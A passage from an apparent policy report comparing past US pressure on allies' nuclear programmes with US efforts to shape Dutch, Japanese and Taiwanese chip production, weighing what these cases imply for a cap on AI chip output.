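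| 1976 | Taiwan was secretly seeking reprocessing technology | No reprocessing on the island | A written promise and a public statement |
| 1977 | The fuel pond at the research reactor had an exit that IAEA safeguards did not cover | Suspension of the reactor, transfer of all plutonium to the United States and an end to work on weapons-usable material | Taiwan accepted, suspended the reactor and closed a laboratory that could produce small amounts of plutonium |
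| 1978 | A military research institute might be running a secret enrichment programme | New assurances from the president | A denial of all such research and of any intention to build a weapon |

The United States had leverage largely because Taiwan's civilian nuclear industry needed equipment and reactor fuel from abroad. A 1978 US law allowed Washington to suspend nuclear exports to a government that violated its safeguards or its nuclear agreement with the United States. American teams also inspected Taiwanese laboratories. Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son and by then president, complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

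The United States was preparing to end its defence treaty with Taiwan while it was making these demands. The American ambassador, Leonard Unger, warned in February 1977 that Taiwan's view of its security would probably affect its nuclear decisions. Chiang gave his firmest promise in September 1978, and three months later Carter announced that the United States would recognise Beijing and let the treaty lapse. A senior Taiwanese official soon argued at a defence symposium that the island needed nuclear weapons and "need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", but others there opposed him. An American team that visited in May 1979 found the scientists highly cooperative and apparently saw no suspicious research.

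But Taiwan later resumed the work. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of its nuclear research institute, became a CIA informant in 1984, and the agency moved him and his family to the United States in January 1988. President Chiang died that month. Ronald Reagan's administration then used Chang's evidence to insist that the new president, Lee Teng-hui, sign another renunciation. American specialists dismantled a plutonium separation plant and oversaw the removal of heavy water and used reactor fuel, according to Cheung. By late 1988 Washington no longer had significant concerns about the programme (The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, 2019).

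Taiwan therefore made its broadest promises while American protection was shrinking, and gave up the plant when it had no defence treaty. A simple exchange of protection for restraint cannot explain this. But Washington still sold Taiwan arms, so it had some protection left to withhold. David Albright, an expert on nuclear proliferation, told Cheung that the United States could have limited its military aid or reduced its security commitment if Taiwan had gone ahead. Taipei may have complied to keep what protection remained, in which case Washington obtained restraint without offering anything new. Taiwan's return to secret work in the 1980s suggests that restraint obtained this way needs constant policing.

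### Assurance, coercion and dependence

Gerzhoy thinks a protector needs both threats and assurances to persuade an ally to give up its nuclear weapons programme. The ally must believe that it will lose protection if it continues the programme and keep that protection if it stops. An ally that receives only assurances can enjoy the guarantee while working on a bomb as insurance, and one that receives only threats has no reason to comply, since it may be abandoned anyway. On this account, threats work best on allies that depend heavily on the protector's armed forces.

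Miller finds the argument persuasive for West Germany but asks how much assurance is enough, including how many troops the protector must station in the country and how closely it must consult its ally on strategy. He also wonders why allies begin weapons programmes if they can foresee the threat. They may hope to keep the work secret or to trade it for more protection. He suggests that in West Germany's case, Washington had not yet shown that it would punish an ally for seeking the bomb.

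Lanoszka prefers economic and technological pressure to threats of abandonment. He thinks preventing proliferation depends mainly on stationing American troops near the ally, because governments treat them as evidence that Washington will fight. Joint planning with those troops also helps Washington restrain the ally. If Washington suddenly withdraws troops, or the ally expects it to, the ally starts to consider other ways to defend itself, and Washington must then repair the guarantee.

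South Korea fits Lanoszka's account well, because its two periods of nuclear activity followed one US troop withdrawal and the announcement of another. West Germany is harder to explain, since it sought nuclear weapons while hosting a very large American force. Lanoszka can answer that West Germany expected cuts to that force, but almost any nervous ally expects cuts, so this answer makes his theory difficult to disprove.

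Taiwan poses a problem for Gerzhoy's account. In 1978 Washington could not credibly promise to keep protecting the island, yet Chiang still gave in on the nuclear programme. Taiwan's need for reactor fuel explains his decision more easily than a promise of defence does. But the two influences are hard to separate, because the United States could cut off Taiwan's nuclear supplies and was also its main source of arms.

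Washington was also more willing to press some allies than others. Kelly (2025), in *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation*, notes that it accommodated Britain, France, Israel and India but coerced West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. He argues that coercing a fellow liberal democracy is risky, because the ally may limit American use of its bases or stop cooperating on technology. But Washington coerced West Germany, which was a democracy, so shared values are at most part of the explanation.

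The political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro argues that Washington presses an ally hard to give up nuclear work when it faces no urgent threat in the ally's region, and goes easy when it needs the ally's help against one. In the 1980s it tolerated much of Pakistan's nuclear work because it needed Pakistan against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. His argument helps to explain the pressure on Taiwan and South Korea, which came as Washington was improving relations with Beijing. Lanoszka suggests that non-proliferation in South Korea may have been partly a by-product of that improvement. If the same pattern held for chips, Washington would press Taipei and Seoul hardest while it was negotiating a cap with China, and least when it wanted their help against China.

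### What the statistics can show

American protection looks ineffective if we simply count the states that considered nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy finds that 12 of 27 states under US protection (44%) explored or pursued them during the Cold War. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, and more than half were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of NATO's 14 members besides the United States had considered a bomb, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

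These counts include governments that only considered a bomb. They also don't show what the same countries would have done without protection. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees significantly reduce an ally's tendency to seek nuclear weapons.

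Both results can be true, because guarantees usually go to states in danger, and these have the most reason to want a bomb. Suppose the US protects 20 threatened states but not 20 safe ones. Ten of the threatened states would have sought nuclear weapons without protection, but only six do with it. Two of the safe states also seek them. The rate is then 30% among protected states and 10% among the others, so protection seems to triple the rate even though it prevented four programmes.

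Researchers can estimate the effect of guarantees more accurately by comparing states that face similar threats, but they cannot observe everything that affects who gets a guarantee. The United States may give its firmest promises to governments it already suspects of wanting a bomb, which would make guarantees look less effective than they are. It may also favour allies with little interest in nuclear weapons, which would have the opposite effect.

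The effect of threats is similarly difficult to measure, because a government that never begins a programme for fear of sanctions leaves little trace, and a list of known programmes will miss the threats' main successes. In work that both Lanoszka and Kelly cite, Miller argues that the prospect of American sanctions has deterred allies from starting programmes, especially since Washington showed its resolve against South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. He finds such threats most effective against states with close military and economic ties to the United States. Lanoszka objects that Washington dealt with South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so it is unclear how widely other allies learned from those cases.

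None of this research measures what it takes to persuade an ally to give up income. It applies to a cap on chip production only to the extent that chips resemble nuclear weapons.

### How far the comparison extends to chips

A defence guarantee is a direct substitute for a nuclear weapon because both deter an attack, so an ally that trusted the guarantee lost little security by giving up the bomb. An ally that limited chip production would also lose income from companies such as TSMC or SK Hynix. A guarantee could replace whatever protection the chips provide as a silicon shield, but not that income.

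Allied weapons programmes earned no export income, and ending them usually left the civilian nuclear industry in place. Japan and West Germany kept their most sensitive plants. South Korea kept its reactors, and Taiwan continued to build nuclear power stations with foreign help. A chip cap would also spare most of the wider industry, but it would limit the part driving the growth in earnings. The closest nuclear parallel to that lost income is the contract that France, as a supplier, gave up in South Korea. The Netherlands and Japan would also be suppliers under a cap, but they would lose years of growth rather than one sale.

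The four allies also gave up mostly plans and research. None surrendered a working arsenal, whereas Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory after a 1994 bargain. Chip factories already exist, and Lanoszka's view that prevention is easier than reversal suggests that restraining them would be harder than stopping those nuclear programmes. A cap that only limited growth would avoid part of this difficulty.

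The NPT helped Washington by turning an American demand into a general rule, and no comparable treaty limits AI chips. But the rule had limited force by itself. Taiwan ratified the NPT in January 1970, before West Germany, South Korea or Japan, yet it later needed the most policing. The NPT also let five states keep nuclear weapons while asking everyone else to forgo them. If a chip cap covered American and Chinese factories too, the four producers could not complain that they alone had to limit production.

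US interests differ even more between the two cases. The United States gained whenever an ally abandoned a weapons programme, and it lost little by withholding reactor fuel or a loan. The equivalent threat today would be to deny TSMC American chip designs or equipment, which would hurt Nvidia and the American companies that buy its products. Allies would have reason to doubt that even an administration that wanted fewer chips would maintain a threat so harmful to American firms.

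Taiwan and South Korea would also have more freedom to resist a cap on chip production. Burr observes that Taiwan's leaders could make nuclear concessions in the 1970s without regard to public opinion because the government was authoritarian. South Korea under Park was also a dictatorship. Both are now democracies, and their governments would have to defend a cap to voters, many of whom work for chip companies or own their shares.

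## What brought the Netherlands and Japan into US controls on chipmaking tools?

The nuclear programmes that US allies gave up had earned them no export income. Controls on chipmaking machines are a closer comparison to a chip cap, because they restrict sales by companies that a cap would also affect. Since 2018 the United States has pressed the Netherlands, and later Japan, to stop selling certain machines to China. Each has agreed to part of what Washington asked.

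### The blocked sale of 2018 and 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, US officials first looked for a legal way to block the delivery. US law could require a licence for many high-tech products made abroad if American parts made up more than 25% of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found it fell below the threshold.

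Washington then had to persuade the Dutch. American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, American officials gave him a classified report on what might happen if China obtained the technology. His government did not renew the licence, and ASML did not ship the $150 million machine.

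Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* says the intelligence report changed Rutte's mind. But *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024) says he decided before the licence expired, which would mean he had not yet seen the report. The Americans had also used threats. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, an American official lectured Dutch diplomats that a good ally would not supply China with such machines, and added that ASML needed American components and that Washington could stop their export to the Netherlands.

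### The understanding of January 2023

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It had consulted allies but at first acted alone. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives two reasons for acting alone. Chinese firms were rushing to buy machines before controls took effect, and American officials wanted to show that they would not ask allies to bear costs the United States would not accept itself.

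This was risky because Dutch and Japanese firms might have developed replacements for the American machines. CSIS estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace those machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

On 27 January 2023, after talks in Washington, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to bar some shipments of their most advanced machinery, according to Swanson's *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (2023). No government published the terms, and some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding". People who knew its contents confirmed to CSIS that the allies would restrict advanced lithography machines and would not sell China substitutes for the tools that American firms had stopped supplying.

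Both governments then wrote their own rules. In March 2023, Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment, to take effect in July. That same month, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced limits on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV. The Dutch rules covered only the most advanced DUV models and took effect on 1 September.

### How US law reaches a machine made abroad

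The foreign direct product rule lets Washington control foreign-made goods if they were made with American technology or software, or in a plant whose equipment was made with American technology or software. A machine with no American parts can therefore fall under US law. The 25% test that ASML's EUV machine passed is a separate rule based on the share of American content in the finished product.

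In October 2022, according to Swanson, the Biden administration applied the product rule to advanced chips but not to the machines that make them. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron could still sell to China if their own governments allowed it, but Washington could extend the rule at any time. Van Gerven (2023) draws on Politico's reporting to argue in *US-Dutch ‘deal’ on export controls reeks of coercion* that this left the Dutch little choice. They could write their own controls and perhaps keep some leeway, or see Washington block ASML's exports anyway. During the talks, CEPA also reported that the US had threatened to stop sales of equipment containing even the smallest amount of US technology.

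Washington followed through in October 2023, four months after the Dutch published their rules, by cutting the 25% threshold to zero for some older DUV machines that the Netherlands had left uncontrolled. The change applied only to a handful of Chinese factories, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US pushes Netherlands, Japan to further restrict chipmaking equipment to China*.

| US measure | What brings a foreign-made machine under US control |
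|---|---|
| Content test at the time of the EUV sale | American parts worth more than 25% of its value |
| October 2023, for some DUV machines going to a few Chinese factories | Any American content |
| December 2024, for a wider range of equipment | Any American chip, including any chip made with American machines |
| MATCH Act, proposed in 2026 | Any American content or any such chip, if the exporting ally lacks matching controls |

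According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the December 2024 definition treats effectively all chips as American because nearly every chip factory uses American machines. Washington exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan, which gave both governments a reason to keep their own controls.

### From requests to a deadline

American requests grew after 2023. ASML had licences to ship three advanced DUV machines to China before the Dutch restrictions took full effect in January 2024, but it cancelled some deliveries at US officials' request, according to Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*. In April 2024, Washington sent a delegation to the Netherlands to press for an end to servicing of machines already in China (Fortune, 2024). By June, it was talking to its allies about adding 11 Chinese factories to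 a list of five restricted ones.

The Netherlands and Japan tightened their controls again in 2024, but according to Tom's Hardware, neither went as far as American lawmakers now want. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, both still let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs. In a January 2025 interview, Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, said that Biden's officials had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from President Trump (Bloomberg, *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025).

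Members of Congress introduced the *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in April 2026. It would give American officials 150 days to persuade every allied supplier country to adopt two kinds of control. One would ban sales of key machines, including all immersion DUV models, to China and other listed countries, with an exception for existing foreign-owned fabs. The other would stop allied companies from supplying or servicing equipment at listed Chinese facilities. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If an ally still had not complied, Washington would have to impose the controls itself. It could lift them once the ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its controls. The law would expire after five years.

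The bill also asks officials to assess incentives that might encourage allies to agree. It names none, and it contains no defence commitment.

The Dutch government has openly opposed the US MATCH Act. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance, in June 2026, when the dispute over ASML was already under way (IO+, *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*). In November the government rejected the bill on grounds of sovereignty and cost (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It also called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 25 November Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that he was focused on making sure the bill did not pass. Its sponsors were trying to attach it to the annual defence act (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks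 To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026).

### Shared concern, fairness and legal pressure

The Dutch government officially explains its controls as a security measure. In June 2023 it argued that advanced equipment could help make chips for military use and that the Netherlands had a special responsibility because of its unique position in the field. *ASML, China, and Dutch national security interests* (van der Putten, 2023) adds that Dutch intelligence considered Chinese data theft the biggest threat to the country's economic security. Schoof later described the two governments as "aligned" on China.

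The Dutch security concern was probably real, but it does not explain the timing. The government had licensed the EUV sale in 2018 and changed course only after a year of American lobbying. In early 2023 ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, doubted that further controls would improve security, since China could already obtain the chips it needed for military purposes.

Equal treatment mattered to both sides. Emily Benson of CSIS told Swanson that the Dutch and Japanese feared foreign competitors would take any Chinese business they gave up. They had reason to, since Wennink complained that American companies had taken the sales ASML lost after 2019. Van der Lugt claims that the October 2022 rules left out American etching tools until Dutch companies protested. Washington made its request easier to accept by restricting many other products first. The sponsors of the MATCH Act now make the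 fairness argument on behalf of American companies. In a statement from Senate Democrats, Senator Pete Ricketts complained that American toolmakers faced stricter limits than their allied competitors.

American legal power probably had the most influence on the final decision in 2023. Washington had threatened a specific loss and could act without Dutch consent, and the measures of October 2023 followed the pattern of its warning. But the United States still preferred an agreement because it depends on allies for some of the machines and for enforcement. In its study of allied law, CSIS concludes that controls also need allied governments that are willing to act.

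Less is known about Japan. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, writes that Washington persuaded Tokyo after a surge in equipment exports to China, and that some Japanese policymakers and industry leaders feared provoking Beijing and hurting firms with many Chinese customers. At about the time he announced the controls, Japan's trade minister promised more of Japanese taxpayers' money for Rapidus, a Japanese company developing advanced chip production.

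### Was protection part of the bargain?

No available source shows that Washington offered either country more protection in return for the controls or threatened to withdraw what it already provided. The nearest claim comes from van der Lugt, who writes that the US government "even put its support to Ukraine on the negotiation table". She cites no source for this, and no other account confirms it.

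Rutte and Biden discussed both Ukraine and chips when they met on 17 January 2023, and Rutte said the Netherlands was considering sending Ukraine a Patriot air-defence system. *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) reports that talks later that month, led by Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also covered both subjects. The shared agenda is weak evidence that one was traded for the other, since these governments discussed Ukraine at most of their meetings that winter. Even if American aid to Ukraine was at stake, that aid was not a security guarantee to the Netherlands.

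Dependence on the United States may have mattered without anyone mentioning it. Van der Putten suggests that the Dutch may have seen support for American policy in Asia as a condition of keeping American power in Europe to balance Russia. NL Times describes a book, based on anonymous sources, in which Rutte tells Wennink in November 2023 that ASML's sales to China have "humiliated" the Dutch government before its most important ally. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML rejected the book's claims as highly inaccurate and denied knowingly breaking any agreement.

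When Dutch ministers stated their terms, they spoke of economic interests. Economics Minister Micky Adriaansens wanted something substantial from Washington in return for new restrictions. CEPA suggested that American chipmakers could make up for ASML's lost sales or that Washington could deepen trade with its allies.

The 2023 understanding is secret, so it may have included US security guarantees, just as Nixon and Sato hid their promise on textiles. But this seems less likely because the Netherlands and Japan already had defence treaties with the United States, and Washington could more easily carry out a threat to cut off ASML's parts or block its exports than a threat to abandon an ally.

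### How The Hague and Tokyo defended their discretion

Neither government wanted to appear to be following American orders. Schreinemacher said that the Netherlands did not want to copy the American measures, and she mentioned neither the United States nor China in her March 2023 letter to parliament. She listed the Dutch aims as preventing undesirable military use, avoiding long-term strategic dependence and keeping the country's technological lead. According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, the legal basis for the Dutch controls included European Union provisions that let a member state restrict exports for reasons of public security or human rights.

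Japan applied its controls to every destination. Its trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the country did "not have one particular country in mind". Naming no target probably lowered the risk of Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that his country "won't just swallow this", and China's foreign minister reminded his Japanese counterpart that the United States had once attacked Japan's chip industry.

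Writing their own rules gave the allies dignity and let them choose which machines to cover, how to judge licence applications and whether to allow servicing. The MATCH Act would remove most of those choices, which helps explain why a government that accepted controls in 2023 is campaigning against it. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the bill's premise that Washington can align allied export rules "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous".

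### What the controls cost

China accounted for a larger share of ASML's revenue after the controls than before them. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the share at 15%, and CEPA gave about the same figure in early 2023. In 2025 it was 29.1% according to Zhang and 33% according to IO+. ASML expects it to fall to about 20% in 2026.

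ASML might have sold even more without the controls, so the rise in sales does not prove that they cost it nothing. CEPA estimated that a ban on older machines could cost up to $1.9 billion in sales. But the 2023 rules still allowed sales of most DUV models, and Chinese firms had a strong reason to buy before the next round of limits. When the Dutch announced their plans in March 2023, ASML expected no material effect on that year's results, according to SpaceWar.

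China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales also rose, from 18% in 2019, according to CSET, to more than 40% in the fiscal year to March 2024, according to the company's own figures. Japan's controls took effect during that fiscal year. PRIO, a Norwegian peace research institute, cites an industry estimate that China bought about a third of all Japanese-made chip equipment before the 2023 rules. Nishimura predicted that the controls would have a limited effect on company earnings, but as a minister defending his own policy, he had an incentive to say so.

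The MATCH Act would require more of the Netherlands than the 2023 agreement did. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. A servicing ban would also stop ASML from working on machines it has already sold. Dutch resistance has grown as US demands have increased, so the relatively easy agreement of 2023 is weak evidence of how the Dutch government would respond to a more demanding one.

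### How far the case carries over to a cap

ASML could lose Chinese customers and still grow because other customers were buying more. Suppose its total sales rise by a hypothetical 25% in 2026 while China's share falls from 29.1% to 20%. Sales to China would then fall by about 14%, but sales elsewhere would rise by 41%. A chip cap would also remove much of the sales elsewhere, because TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would have less reason to buy machines for new AI chip factories.

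The United States also asked its allies to deny technology to a potential adversary. Limiting what ASML may sell to TSMC or to an American fab would need a different justification. The Dutch government could argue that uncontrolled AI threatens public security, but a rule on total sales might look more like trade policy, which the European Union decides collectively. Van der Lugt argues that the October 2023 measures had already moved from security into trade policy, and she wants the EU to consider its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law for responding to economic pressure from other countries. ASML also depends on German suppliers, including the optics company Zeiss, which CNAS (2026) identifies as another bottleneck, so the German government would have a stake in any Dutch decision.

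A global cap could be easier for the Dutch and Japanese to accept than the tool controls in one respect, because if China joined, they would not have to single it out or fear its retaliation for signing. Both governments tried to make their 2023 rules look neutral between countries, and a global cap would actually be neutral.

American legal power over chip exports would carry over only partly to a limit on chip production. Even before the Dutch and Japanese agreed to their controls, Taiwan had said publicly that it would support enforcement of the product rule for advanced chips. A future administration could try to use the rule against accelerators made beyond an agreed limit. But an export rule restricts where goods go, so a plant could still make chips for use at home unless Washington also cut off its tools and servicing. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, an American official, discussed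 "a cap on the levels that they can grow to in China" for South Korean and Taiwanese fabs there. He was referring to how advanced their chips could become, and Washington had power over those fabs because they needed its permission to buy American equipment.

Security guarantees would give the United States little leverage over the Dutch, because abandoning the Netherlands over ASML would also damage the NATO guarantee to its neighbours. Japan has its own treaty with the United States and is much closer to China, so an additional promise could be worth more to it. However, the 2023 controls provide no evidence that Japan asked for one.

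## Has Washington already tied Taiwan's defence to its chip industry?

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked Taiwan's protection to its chips on television. He wanted more of the chips that Americans use to be made in the United States. Although he was asking for production to be relocated rather than capped, this is the closest recent case to the trade that a cap might involve. No reliable account shows American officials bargaining with military protection when they pressed the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking tools.

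### The 50-50 proposal

In a NewsNation interview on 28 September 2025, Lutnick said he had told Taiwan that it was "vital for you to have us produce 50%", meaning half of the chips needed "for American consumption" (Nusca, 2025, *Why the U.S. wants to move half its chip production needs stateside*). He argued partly on military grounds, saying that Taiwan made 95% of advanced chips and asking how the United States could get the chips it would need to protect the island. Liu notes in *Taiwan says it will resist pressure from Washington* that he did not say what Washington would do if China attacked.

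Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick was making a threat or a promise. In *Has Lutnick signalled the end of Taiwan’s ‘silicon shield’ against Beijing?*, Chung took him to mean that Washington could not guarantee Taiwan's defence unless a significant share of chip production moved. According to *Taiwan pressured to move 50% of chip production*, he suggested that the United States would offer "some kind of security guarantee" to close the deal. That phrase would make the exchange of protection for chips almost explicit, but neither Liu nor Nusca reports it.

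Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who leads Taiwan's tariff negotiations, rejected the idea three days later. She said Taiwan "will not agree" to a 50-50 split, that her team had never promised one and that the latest round of talks had not covered it. Hsu Yu-chen, a legislator from the opposition Kuomintang, called the demand "outright plunder".

### The disputed 40%

Lutnick later lowered the figure to 40%, but he kept changing what it was a share of.

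| Date | What Lutnick said | How Taipei responded |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The United States should make about half of the chips it needs | Cheng refused to split production |
| January 2026 | The goal was to bring 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain to the United States | Cheng called 40% an American self-sufficiency goal that Taiwan would not meet alone |
| February 2026 | The United States should have a 40% market share in leading-edge chipmaking | Cheng said moving 40% of Taiwan's capacity was "impossible" |
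| September 2026 | Taiwan would bring 40% of its chip production to America | Trade officials had not answered a broadcaster's questions by airtime |

The January and February statements come from Newsmax's *Taiwan* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Cheng's January reply comes from 聯合新聞網's *美國要台灣40%半導體產能？*. Chen and Chi's *Lutnick* covers the September claim.

The definitions lead to different requests. Suppose the world makes 100 units of advanced chips, of which Taiwan makes 90 and American buyers need 60. To make half of what American buyers need, plants in the United States would have to produce 30 units, which could come from any company. Moving half of Taiwan's output would mean shifting 45 units out of Taiwanese plants.

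Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin said in January that he did not know how Lutnick had calculated the 40%. 林's *台半導體40％移美？* reports that his ministry expected Taiwan to have 85% of production and the United States 15% in 2030 for chips made with five-nanometre or finer processes, shifting to 80% and 20% by 2036. Kung thought Washington might also be counting American plants owned by Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. On Taipei's account, it had joined an American programme without agreeing to hand over a fixed share of its industry.

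### What the two sides signed

The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on investment on 15 January 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* lists its main terms, which do not include a 40% target. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in producing chips, energy and AI in the United States, and Taiwan would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees to help its companies expand there. In return, Washington would limit its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, down from 20%.

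The memorandum also covers future chip tariffs under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. A Taiwanese company building an American plant may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying these tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times its new capacity once the plant is finished. These terms reward companies for adding capacity, which a cap on chip production would discourage.

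The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), which do the work of embassies, then signed a broader trade agreement on 12 February. It takes effect only after Taiwan's legislature approves it, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026).

The section on economic and national security in AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* contains no promise to defend Taiwan. It comes closest in a clause under which the American side will work to "streamline and enhance defense trade", but the clause names no weapons, and a proposed arms package has stalled. Taiwan resolves to spend more than 3% of its GDP on defence each year, a plan it had already announced.

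Most of the section lists Taiwan's duties. Taiwan must align its export controls with American ones, keep advanced chips from being diverted to China and other listed adversaries, and prosecute violators. The rewards and penalties are commercial. Washington will consider how well Taiwan has carried out these duties when deciding whether to grant it tariff exceptions. If Taiwan signs a free trade agreement with China, Washington may end the deal and bring back the earlier tariff. Under the deal, Washington can still impose new tariffs for economic or national security, and either side can leave with six months' notice.

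Taiwan therefore gave up some control over its trade policy, as Morrow's theory of unequal alliances would predict, but under the published terms it received tariff relief instead of security.

### What Taiwan has done since

In July 2026, TSMC added $100 billion to its American investment, for a total of $265 billion and 12 planned facilities. The US government credited the January deal, according to NIST, the American standards agency. But TSMC had already committed $165 billion by March 2025, before Lutnick's interview, and its chairman, C.C. Wei, attributed the new money to strong demand from American customers. When President Trump later claimed the company was investing $500 billion, Taiwan's economics ministry responded that TSMC had announced $265 billion, according to 三立新聞網's *川普稱台晶片公司投資美國5千億美元*.

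Taiwan is trying to keep the centre of the industry at home. The day after TSMC's announcement, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reported that the government would work to keep the company's most advanced technology on the island. Two weeks earlier, Kung had said that American capacity was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026).

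Taiwan's plan to make unauthorised AI chip exports to China a crime is the clearest policy change. Until it takes effect, prosecutors must charge suspected smugglers under other laws. Kung, a Taiwanese minister, said in October that Taiwan's rules would match some American ones because "we have made quite some commitments" in the trade agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. He did not say when the new controls would begin. He directly attributed a limit on AI chip sales to a bargain with Washington, but the limit applies only to China and the bargain was about trade.

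### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan objected to relocation because they believe chips help protect the island. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the name for this idea in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*. The argument is that China might hesitate to attack because a war would interrupt the supply of chips to its own economy, and that other countries, above all the United States, might defend Taiwan because they cannot do without its chips.

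The shield restrains Beijing only if Beijing cares more about economic losses than political aims. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has vowed to annex it, by force if necessary. A government willing to risk a war with the United States might also accept a shortage of chips. American export controls weaken this deterrent further, because China has less to lose from a halt in production if it cannot legally buy the most advanced chips. Taiwan's new controls would have the same effect.

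Goldstein (2026) criticises the claim that dependence brings help. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, he argues that protecting TSMC's plants cannot justify American intervention against a nuclear-armed China. He worries that the company's American investments might pull the United States into a war, and says they could come to look like "a large bribe".

Dependence on Taiwan's chips could also make Washington want to avoid fighting. Taiwanese fabs need foreign machines and materials, and a war might stop production even if the United States won. In an invented example, losing Taiwan's chips would cost Americans $1 trillion. If Washington fights, there is a 20% chance that the plants keep supplying it, and if it stays out, there is a 50% chance that China takes the island with the plants intact and keeps selling to American buyers. Fighting would then save an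 expected $200 billion and staying out $500 billion, so dependence favours staying out. If the two chances were reversed, it would favour fighting. Washington would also have other reasons to fight or not.

Before an attack, dependence on Taiwan's chips gives Washington a good reason to threaten to fight, because deterring China would preserve the whole supply. If deterrence fails, that dependence may give Washington much less reason to carry out the threat, and Beijing can work this out too. The silicon shield argument therefore supports American efforts to deter China more than it supports the belief that American forces would come.

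### How relocation and a cap would affect the shield

Hsu thinks moving chip production to the United States would weaken Taiwan's silicon shield because Washington would need the island less. Lutnick presented the move as a condition for protecting Taiwan, arguing that American forces could not rely on chips from a war zone. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer ties between American and Taiwanese companies could give Washington a larger stake in the island, though the administration's forceful approach has damaged Taiwanese trust. Each of these effects is plausible, and their relative size probably depends on how much capacity the United States builds.

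So far, relocation has meant building new plants in the United States rather than closing old ones in Taiwan. Cheng said in February that Taiwan's capacity would "only continue to grow". A cap would end that growth, and each new American plant would then compete with Taiwan for a share of a fixed total. Suppose Taiwan and the United States together make 100 units of advanced chips today, 95 of them in Taiwan, and the split shifts to 80 to 20 after ten years, as Kung's ministry expects for 2036. The table shows Taiwan's output with and without a cap on their combined production.

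| | Combined output after ten years | Taiwan's output | Change for Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, 20% growth a year | 619 | 495 | Five times today's |
| Cap at today's level | 100 | 80 | 16% lower |

A cap would leave Taiwan's plants in place, but some of them would have to make fewer AI chips if the American expansion continued. TSMC itself could not fill new fabs in Arizona without cutting production in Taiwan. An American president would obviously prefer to leave the Taiwanese plants idle.

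The effect on Taiwan's silicon shield depends on how the agreement divides total chip production. If it fixed each country's share at today's level, Taiwan would keep its 95 units and the United States could not end its dependence by making more chips at home. That would preserve the shield better than present policy does. Taipei might value a fixed share more than a vague promise of protection, but Washington would have to give up expanding its domestic share, a goal Lutnick has pursued since 2025.

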